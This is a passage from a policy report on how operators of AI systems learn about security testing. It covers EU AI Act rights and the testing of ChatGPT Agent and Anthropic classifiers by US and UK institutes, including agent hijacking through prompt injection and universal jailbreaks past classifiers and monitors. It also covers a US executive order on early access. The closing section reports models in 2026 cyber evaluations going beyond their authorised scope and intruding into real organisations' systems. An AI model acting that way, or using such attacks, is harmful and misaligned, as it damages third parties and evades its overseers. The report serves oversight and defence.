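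Still, an operator that builds its own application can argue for more information than Annex XII lists. The annex is a minimum, and Article 53 requires the documents to give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A tendency to obey instructions hidden in PDFs is surely a limitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code's *Transparency Chapter*, downstream providers can ask for further information they need for this understanding or to comply with the Act. Signatories must normally answer within 14 days, subject to protections for trade secrets.

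The insurer should make a narrow request, such as for the success rate of instructions hidden in uploaded documents, the number of attempts per attack and the defences that were switched on. A developer would find this harder to refuse than a request for "all red-teaming results". If the developer refuses, Article 89 allows downstream providers to complain to the AI Office. The complaint process is slow, and few companies will want a dispute with a supplier they depend on, so the insurer should plan to run its own tests whatever answer it gets.

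### High-risk systems

Operators have stronger rights when the whole AI system is "high-risk". This class includes AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. In insurance, Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. It probably doesn't cover an assistant that answers claims emails, but it would if the insurer used that assistant to set life insurance premiums.

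Article 13 requires a high-risk system to come with instructions for use. These must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the developer tested the system, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. This provision gives ordinary operators their clearest right to security information under the Act. The instructions can fall short of a test report, though, because a developer could state a level of cybersecurity without describing any attacks.

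Article 15 requires the system to resist attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, its defences must deal with data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The list doesn't name prompt injection, but the general rule plainly covers an outsider who uses hidden instructions to redirect the system.

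For most of these systems, nobody outside the developer has to check the result before release. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers of Annex III systems generally assess themselves, without a notified body (an outside organisation authorised to check products). Developers of biometric systems, however, can choose self-assessment only if they fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, they need a notified body. Operators must follow the instructions and monitor the system in use, but the Act has no equivalent of the rule in EN 304 223 that every operator test a system before deploying it.

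An operator also legally becomes the developer if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts another system to a high-risk use, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. A company that adapts a general chatbot to screen job applicants would then have to meet Article 15 itself, even though it has never seen the model's inner workings.

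Article 25 is meant to help with this by requiring the developer of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the developer needs to comply. This is more concrete than "support" in EN 304 223, because the parties can judge the help by whether it enables the developer to comply. The article exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. However, a small company that downloads a free model seems unlikely to get the model's developer to sign such an agreement.

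### Duties in force and signatories

These rights do not apply yet, because the digital omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, postponed the high-risk rules a few days before most of them were due to apply. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

| Duties | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Adversarial testing of systemic-risk models (Article 55) | In force since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
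| Documents for authorities and downstream providers (Article 53) | In force since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 13, 15 and 25 for Annex III systems | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for AI in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the high-risk rules, which were delayed partly because standards were late. According to the European Parliament timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

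The Commission can now request information about general-purpose models, demand access to them or order their recall. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the year before these powers began as a grace period in which developers could work with the AI Office.

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code in August 2025. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has made the promises about outside evaluators but has not promised to answer downstream providers within 14 days. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the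 list. The Act still binds companies that have not signed if they offer their models in the EU. They have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying, which need not involve outside evaluators.

### How much operators should learn

The main reasons for telling operators more are practical. A developer that has measured how often its model obeys hidden instructions can easily share the figure. If it doesn't, thousands of customers have to repeat roughly the same test, and most will do it worse or not at all. The AI Office cannot make up for this, because it sees the model's results but not the insurer's mailbox and database.

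Developers have two serious reasons to limit what they disclose. A full report can reveal to competitors how they build their filters and train their models. It can also help attackers, because almost anyone can open an account and build an application, so a document that goes to every downstream provider is close to public. The insurer also has no need for many of the results, such as how the model performed on questions about pathogens.

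These are good reasons to withhold working attacks and the details of filters, but weaker reasons to withhold success rates. A rate for each type of attack, with the number of attempts and the defences in use, would help the insurer decide whether to let the assistant send email without a person's approval. The rates would also show attackers which models are weakest, which is a real drawback, but attackers could find that out by trying the models. The code already settles a similar conflict over outside evaluators' findings after release by setting a time limit, normally 30 business days, but it sets no such limit for weaknesses that developers find themselves.

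## ChatGPT Agent: testing by US and UK government institutes

In 2025 OpenAI let two government institutes attack ChatGPT Agent, although no law required it to. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, looked for ways a stranger could take over a user's agent. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for ways a user could get past the safeguards against biological weapons.

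The arrangement with the US institute began in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported that the institute would have access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release, and would send the companies feedback.

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks by itself. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it can operate a web browser on a remote computer, run code and read from connected services such as Google Drive. Users can also log it into their email. If an employee of the insurer logged it into the claims mailbox, any claimant could send text to a program that can read the whole mailbox.

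### CAISI's attack on the released product

CAISI used its early access to learn how ChatGPT Agent worked, and attacked the product after its release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the main public account. CAISI's team found two new vulnerabilities, and at first thought attackers couldn't use them because other security measures stood in the way. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this first judgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI.)

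The team then combined the two vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection in which planted text redirects an agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used it to control the computer systems the agent had access to in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. At the insurer, the damage might have spread from the mailbox to every other service the employee had logged in to for the agent.

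OpenAI has not published the details, but the general reason the attack took two kinds of skill is fairly clear. A software flaw often sits behind a barrier, such as a rule that outsiders cannot send commands to a certain component. A software-security specialist may reasonably call the flaw harmless as long as the barrier holds. But an agent works behind the barrier while reading text from outside, so an attacker who can steer the agent may be able to reach the flaw. A specialist in prompt injection, meanwhile, might hijack the agent, run into the limits on what it can do, and never notice the software flaw that would remove those limits.

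If two specialist teams had worked separately, each could have written a reassuring report. An operator that hires one company for a penetration test and another for a prompt injection test should therefore ask them to share their findings with each other, including those that seem harmless.

CAISI had people with both skills and had worked on hijacking before. NIST describes earlier tests in which its staff spent several days improving AgentDojo, a public framework for testing agents, and tried new attacks they had developed with UK AISI. For ChatGPT Agent, the team also used the agent itself to help look for vulnerabilities.

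OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, but customers were already using the product. OpenAI doesn't say when the flaws were discovered, so customers cannot tell how long they were exposed. It also doesn't say how many attempts the 50% success rate is based on. If that rate held outside the test, an attacker who planted the same text in front of ten vulnerable agents could expect to take over about five.

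### UK AISI's cycle of test and repair

UK AISI began its work in May 2025, before ChatGPT Agent came out, and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. It looked for universal jailbreaks, using queries OpenAI supplied about biological threats.

These jailbreaks had to get through several safeguards. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier checked whether a conversation was about biology. If it was, a second model (the monitor) assessed whether the answer was safe to show. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught 96% of biology-related content, and the monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content in a set of deliberately hard examples. OpenAI could also ban users who kept trying.

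OpenAI gave UK AISI far more than a customer would get:

| What OpenAI provided | How it helps a tester |
|---|---|
| Prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public | Finds weaknesses before customers rely on the safeguards |
| "Helpful-only" variants of the model, with certain guardrails removed | Shows what the model could reveal if an attack got through |
| Internal policy on biological misuse | Shows exactly what the safeguards should block |
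| The monitor's written reasoning | Shows why the monitor caught or missed an attack |
| Selective disabling of safeguards and account bans | Allows tests of one layer at a time, without losing the account |

In each round, UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met roughly once a week. OpenAI also built special configurations when something in UK AISI's results needed a closer look.

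The early rounds used o3, an older OpenAI model, with earlier safeguards. By the launch of ChatGPT Agent in July, testers had completed four rounds and found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the new product. OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven. When it published the system card, it had not yet given the institutes the updated system for further testing, so customers could rely only on OpenAI's claim that the patches worked.

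In total, UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing how the product was engineered and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies. It also trained some classifiers further, and used the universal jailbreaks UK AISI had found to test whether its monitoring had improved.

Some of the most useful findings were about the product's configuration, which allowed harmful content to enter or leave the system without passing through the moderation classifier. Tests of the model alone would have missed this.

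### What deep access shows about an ordinary attacker

An ordinary attacker would find it harder than the testers did to develop the seven universal attacks, because attackers cannot read the monitor's reasoning or ask OpenAI to stop banning them. UK AISI judged that the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI expects that these flags would get a real attacker banned. It has some evidence from a trial in which it sent two days of red-teaming traffic through its normal enforcement process. The process flagged every active red teamer for review, and staff banned their accounts.

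This is good evidence about the first person to develop an attack, but much weaker evidence about people who copy it. Somebody who gets a finished jailbreak from a friend or a forum can skip the failed attempts that would have given them away. An attacker might also spread the attempts over several accounts, which OpenAI tries to detect, or practise on another company's model.

Other testers found less. FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks on ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past only some of the defences. OpenAI also recruited 16 experienced red teamers with relevant doctorates, who used a pre-release version of the ordinary web interface. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. OpenAI patched these or decided on review that the content was allowed. Skilled people can evidently find problems without seeing the monitor's reasoning,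 but these testers had to work hard to find a few.

Account bans offer much less protection against hijacking, because someone who hides an instruction in a web page doesn't need an OpenAI account. CAISI's result is also closer to a real attack, because its team attacked the released product. However, few criminals would have seen the design early, as the team did.

Security companies also found serious flaws in OpenAI's agents. Aurascape (2025) reported one in ChatGPT's agent mode on 4 August, and OpenAI patched it within two weeks. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) describes another, which Radware found in Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent.

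### What operators learned between July and September

Operators first learned about the testing from the system card, published on launch day. In it, OpenAI named the two institutes and reported the seven attacks on the biological safeguards. For prompt injection, which matters more to most operators, OpenAI said only that several cybersecurity organisations, which it did not name, had done the red teaming. It withheld details of the attacks to avoid helping attackers.

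OpenAI did publish scores for how often the model resisted planted instructions, alongside those of an earlier browsing agent:

| Test of the model alone | ChatGPT Agent | Earlier agent (o3 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions or data theft attempts, text browser | 99.5% | not given |
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Protecting data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
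| Refusing to fetch sensitive data and send it out | 67% | 75% |

The last two rows should have worried the insurer. In the hardest test, the new model failed to resist a third of the attempts to make it fetch and leak data, and it did worse than its predecessor. These scores exclude the filters and other defences around the model, so the complete product would presumably have done better, but OpenAI gave no figure for it.

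A careful operator could also have concluded from the launch restrictions that nobody should leave the agent alone with confidential files. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory, limited what the agent's code could download, and made the agent ask before actions such as sending an email. In sensitive places such as a mailbox, the agent paused if the user stopped watching.

The seven universal attacks in the card concerned biological misuse. VentureBeat misread the card and told security managers that the attacks could compromise any conversation. It also discussed them together with data theft through web pages. A manager who relied on the article might have thought that government testers had found and closed seven ways to hijack the agent.

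On 12 September, eight weeks after the launch, OpenAI described the two flaws that CAISI had found. Customers had nothing to install, because OpenAI runs the product and had already fixed the flaws. But an attacker who had impersonated an employee on other websites could have left traces there, and a customer would need to know when the product was vulnerable to know which records to check. OpenAI did not publish those dates or say whether anybody had used the flaws.

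The institutes did the testing, but they left the companies to publish the findings and added little themselves. On the same day, the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that both companies had given it in-depth access and referred readers to the companies' posts for the findings. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) did much the same on 25 September.

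### Anthropic's work with the same institutes

Anthropic published its own account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on the same day as OpenAI. It describes both institutes' tests of Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which are filters that detect and block jailbreaks. The institutes attacked several versions before Anthropic deployed them with models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and continued afterwards.

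Anthropic's support was similar to OpenAI's and in some ways more extensive. It gave the testers models with protections ranging from none to the full set, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added defence. They could see the classifiers' scores as they worked. Anthropic also shared its safeguard designs, internal safeguards reports and a record of known vulnerabilities, which helped the testers focus their search. At critical times the teams were in contact every day.

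The testers found vulnerabilities both before and after deployment. In response to one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness, because a patch would have stopped only that one attack. This is probably the strongest example in either company's account of outside testing changing a design.

Anthropic's post is less informative for operators than OpenAI's. It omits the number of findings, the success rates and the repair times. Anthropic mentions prompt injection, but the attacks it describes targeted the classifiers. They don't show how easily a stranger could hijack a customer's agent, which CAISI investigated at OpenAI.

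### Continuing work or one test before launch

OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations "can go deeper and yield more value" than one-off evaluations before a launch. Anthropic likewise found that sustained work uncovers more complex vulnerabilities, though it still sees value in single evaluations. Both companies have direct experience of this work, but neither made a controlled comparison, and both benefit from an arrangement that does not delay a release.

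There are good reasons to believe them. A tester who leaves after one report cannot check whether the repair worked or attack whatever replaced the broken part. A single test can also go wrong by accident. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, was evaluating ChatGPT Agent's capabilities for the 2025 system card when the agent's behaviour apparently changed. Instead of working through long chains of steps, it began answering after one short chain, and its scores fell. A tester with access only during those few days of lower scores would have underestimated the agent.

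However, UK AISI had unusual access and a developer that made repairs between rounds, as well as more time, and its results cannot show which of these mattered most. A shorter test of a newer model suggests that the repairs matter a lot. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes a test in which SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio found that an early variant without the outer classifiers rarely refused requests related to evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every one. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so users would have been protected anyway, but the test led OpenAI to strengthen an inner layer in less than three weeks.

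In a long collaboration, testers who need the developer's goodwill to keep their access may hesitate to criticise it in public. There is no sign that this happened in 2025, but the institutes published so little that outsiders could hardly tell. A launch date also gives testers some leverage, because the developer can still postpone the release. If testing will continue anyway, the developer can be tempted to release now and fix problems later.

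Operators need a test before launch that covers the version they are about to use, and later tests that look for problems the first one missed, as CAISI's did.

### Tests and access in 2026

Both institutes have tested 2026 models, but most of their published tests do not measure how easily an attacker could hijack a model. OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 includes separate evaluations by CAISI and UK AISI of the model's hacking skills. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes UK AISI evaluations of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and of how well monitoring can catch it misbehaving. In December, UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported how the two models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, attacked a practice network.

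The closest successor to the 2025 work is a public competition to attack AI agents, which CAISI ran with UK AISI and the security company Gray Swan. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the competition. The institutes do not seem to have published another joint attack on a single company's finished product.

CAISI's access has grown. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI had signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

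UK AISI's access to unreleased models has become less certain. In September, Ticong (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had not let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, weeks after UK AISI reported that the previous model had taken unauthorised actions during testing. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) that the US government then reversed its position.

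The interruption lasted 17 days. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI cannot legally compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. Collaboration can therefore stop at short notice, so an operator should ask its supplier which version the institute last tested.

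## The US executive order of June 2026 on early government access

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the US government their most powerful models before other outsiders receive them. Taking part is voluntary, as it was when CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent. CAISI looked for ways to hijack a product, whereas the order focuses on how well a model can hack other computers. The order does little to help operators learn how easily someone could attack the model itself, which they also need to know.

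### From benchmark to early access

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's official text in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the scheme. The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency, part of the Department of Defense. CISA is a civilian agency that helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has only a consulting role.

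The agencies' first task is to create a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". It probably includes tasks such as finding an unknown flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it, but outsiders can't check. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes the final decision after consulting CISA and White House officials. Read strictly, the order lets the director decide only where the threshold lies, but lawyers and reporters generally take it to mean that the director also decides whether each model is covered.

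A developer can ask whether a model it is developing counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". News reports often shorten this to 30 days before release, but the public release may come much later than the release to partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 considered appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code. But 30 days is a maximum, so the government could get much less time, such as three days.

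The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together, to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A power company could use the new model to find and repair flaws in its own systems before criminals get an equally capable tool. The order doesn't specify who can be a trusted partner or how long the partners have exclusive access to the model. It states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or approval process for new models.

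### Hacking skill and resistance to attack

The benchmark can easily miss the weakness that worries the insurer. A model that is mediocre at hacking could obey every instruction hidden in a claimant's PDF and still score below the threshold, so the agencies would never examine it.

The designation would be somewhat useful to the insurer. If a stranger hijacks an agent that is good at hacking, the damage may spread well beyond the mailbox, so the insurer would have good reason to keep such a model off its internal network. But the order doesn't require the government to publish a list of covered models, and system cards often report hacking ability anyway.

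The agencies could also run security tests during their 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers this possibility and suggests that early review may help agencies detect vulnerabilities sooner. It adds that participating developers could face more probing questions about their red-teaming results. An agency that asked those questions would learn much of what an operator wants to know, but the order doesn't require it to ask them or to pass on the answers.

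CAISI has experience with such tests but may have less freedom to report on them. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government implements the order.

### Who receives the findings

| Recipient | What the order provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
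| Government agencies | Benchmark results and access to covered models | A duty to test how easily attackers could hijack a model |
| Developers and researchers | The agencies' assessments, "as appropriate" | A deadline or a right to see them |
| Trusted partners | Early access to the model | A right to the findings |
| Operators of critical infrastructure | Help in obtaining security tools and, where appropriate, covered models | A right to the findings |
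| Everyone else | Patches for software flaws, through a clearinghouse | Information about tests of the models |

Early access could still help a trusted partner a great deal. If the insurer were one, its engineers could connect the unreleased model to a copy of the claims system and test it with hidden instructions before the launch, but they would have to do all the testing themselves. The order's examples of infrastructure operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, few of which are likely to have staff who could do this.

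The clearinghouse opened in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury manages the clearinghouse, which will use closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos to look for software flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Officials worked with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute on a platform that receives reports of flaws found with AI. The clearinghouse is also meant to validate the flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches, according to the law firm Steptoe. At the launch, the White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun collecting and prioritizing vulnerabilities.

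Gold Eagle could warn the insurer about a flaw in its mail server or in the software that connects the model to the claims database. It is much less suited to prompt injection, because a model's tendency to follow planted text doesn't come from one faulty line of code and usually can't be removed with a patch. The clearinghouse's budget is also uncertain, since the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it for 2027.

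### A framework that few people have read

The order left the detailed terms for participating developers to a separate framework. An official said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not reveal its contents or say when companies would start using it. The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

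Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people with knowledge of meetings the White House held with industry on 4 August. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release, which makes the results more relevant to customers but leaves less time to fix any problems the agencies find.

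The framework excludes open-weight models, so operators that run them can expect no findings from it. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

Officials did not let the companies involved scan or photograph the framework document, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from 9 September. Companies still had questions about how to approach the government and who would review their models. The framework had no process for reporting incidents to the public. CBS News (2026) found the text still unpublished on 10 September, and the White House does not appear to have released it by early December.

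It is also unclear how many developers have used the framework. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models", but he didn't say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased one (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

Trump's AI task force, a newer body, has since taken on some of the oversight. In October it told developers to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). On 3 December its chairs and company leaders agreed on deadlines under a nonbinding accord, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). It is unclear how the accord relates to the order's framework.

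### The case for secrecy

The government has good reasons to classify the benchmark. If the tasks were public, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would no longer measure real skill. Some tasks may involve unrepaired flaws that the government knows about. Detailed results would also show criminals and foreign spies which model is most worth stealing.

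These reasons are much weaker for the framework. The order classifies only the benchmarking process and neither requires nor forbids publication of the rest. An attacker would gain very little from knowing how a company applies for a review or what qualifies a hospital as a trusted partner. Secrecy may let officials change the terms quickly and negotiate with each company, but it also keeps everyone else from knowing the terms. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and that smaller and open-source developers worried about a market that favours closed, "government-approved" models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published.

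### How voluntary the scheme is

The administration's main argument for voluntary participation is that heavy regulation would slow American companies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the United States ahead in AI. A voluntary scheme can also start without a new law from Congress. Willing developers tend to give testers better help. In 2025, for example, OpenAI provided UK AISI with special configurations and met with it weekly, which would have been hard to write into a statute.

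Delay also creates security risks. The law firm Fenwick gives the example of a known flaw that a developer plans to fix in its next model. If a compulsory review held up that model, customers would have to keep using the flawed one.

The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. A developer with something to hide has the most reason to decline, and the operators who buy its model may never find out that it declined.

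In practice, the government has put considerable pressure on the largest developers. In June it placed an export control order on Anthropic, which then withdrew its Mythos and Fable models. Hadas Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, and that OpenAI agreed. The government later lifted the restrictions on Anthropic, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly in July. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that both companies' lists of early-access partners now need government approval, although the White House calls participation voluntary. A developer that has seen a competitor treated this way may not feel free to refuse.

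### The dispute over British testing

The order doesn't settle whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. This became a practical problem for UK AISI in September, when the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before developers shared the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model", which suggests that US agencies were by then reviewing models routinely, whether or not they used the August framework.

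*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the news broke two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations. It said it was working with the US government to expand access to more partners at home and abroad, so foreign operators had to wait, as did the British testers.

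The American position has some logic, because a model that is very good at finding flaws will find them in US government systems too, and every additional holder of an unreleased model makes a leak more likely. But when the launch date is fixed, whoever tests later has less time. If US agencies take three of the four weeks before a launch, UK AISI has one week left. A US review can't replace the institute's work, because the institute also tests safeguards against misuse, which the order's benchmark doesn't cover.

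The Telegraph made the reversal public on 11 October. According to The Straits Times, neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded when Reuters asked about it. UK AISI has since published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, which almost certainly needed OpenAI's help.

### The proposal to use research centres

Many critics object to the NSA's central role. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision. Tech Policy Press contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria and keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says a developer that disagrees with a designation has little basis for challenging it, because the record is classified and the standard is undefined.

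In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch its mistakes. The agency might designate a harmless model and needlessly delay its release, or miss a dangerous one. Developers who can't see whether the agency treats them all alike may also decide the scheme isn't worth their time.

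Liu proposes that the Department of Defense give the testing to federally funded research centres, which are nonprofit or university institutions working under long-term government contracts. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. A centre would receive the model directly from the developer, test it on isolated computers and keep full logs. For each standard, it would then report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it falls short, or that the result is undetermined. The Director of the NSA would still make the decision, but would use the centre's evidence. The US government already buys cloud services in a similar way, with outside assessors testing a service and officials deciding whether to accept the risk.

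The estimated cost is $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, for about 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. That is roughly $1.5 million per evaluation in later years, if the lowest cost is for 15 evaluations and the highest is for 30. Liu prefers the centres to CAISI because CAISI has a very small budget and is not a national security agency.

The centres' contracts restrict outside work, which would keep them independent of developers. They would be less independent of the government, because the NSA is part of the department that funds them. Liu concedes that they are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement on the current arrangement.

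The second half of the proposal would have NIST consult the public and publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The order has no public criteria, so places could go to companies with good connections. Liu cites an earlier CISA partnership that never published its membership criteria and drew its first members largely from the biggest cloud and security companies. NIST's criteria might include a specific role in protecting infrastructure, the ability to keep the model secure and a willingness to log its use. A business relationship with the developer could not be the basis for selection. Small operators such as rural hospitals would benefit most, because they could see what they need to do to qualify.

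Liu suggests that the centres might also test whether a model's safeguards withstand repeated jailbreaking, which would bring the scheme closer to a security test. But the centres' reports would be classified, and the proposal doesn't include a version for operators.

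## Outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and two of their outside testers discovered that AI models had acted on real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The testers and developers then tightened their rules for such tests. That autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, with limits on what the evaluators can publish.

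The tests that went wrong were capability evaluations, for which the testers had switched off some of the safeguards against hacking. Security testers face a similar danger because they provoke AI agents into misbehaving, and they must keep those agents away from real systems.

### The incidents of July 2026

UK AISI, which had spent months attacking OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, started a routine cyber evaluation on 25 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into two simulated networks. The institute set the scope itself. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions listed the networks the models could attack and several systems that were off limits. The institute gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but it didn't tell them what they must not do online.

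In 10 of the runs, a model went beyond the scope and targeted real people and organisations on the live internet. UK AISI counted 19 such events. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in the same run. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. It stopped the related tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. Later that day it disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the authorities, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. OpenAI heard about the events on 3 August, six days after the institute detected them. The unsanctioned activity had begun as early as 25 July. The team caught it through general security monitoring, because the institute had no system for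 watching the tests as they ran.

The other outside tester was Irregular, a company that builds and runs cyber evaluations for AI developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access. Irregular's test environment was connected to the internet, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's instructions also did not limit where the models could search for their target.

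Neither company noticed for months. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the earliest of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations and began a search of its records that covered 141,006 test runs. It identified the three incidents the next day and notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the organisations before it published its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In the most serious case, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data.

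On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached a real website from Irregular's test environment. These models, too, had been told that they had no internet access.

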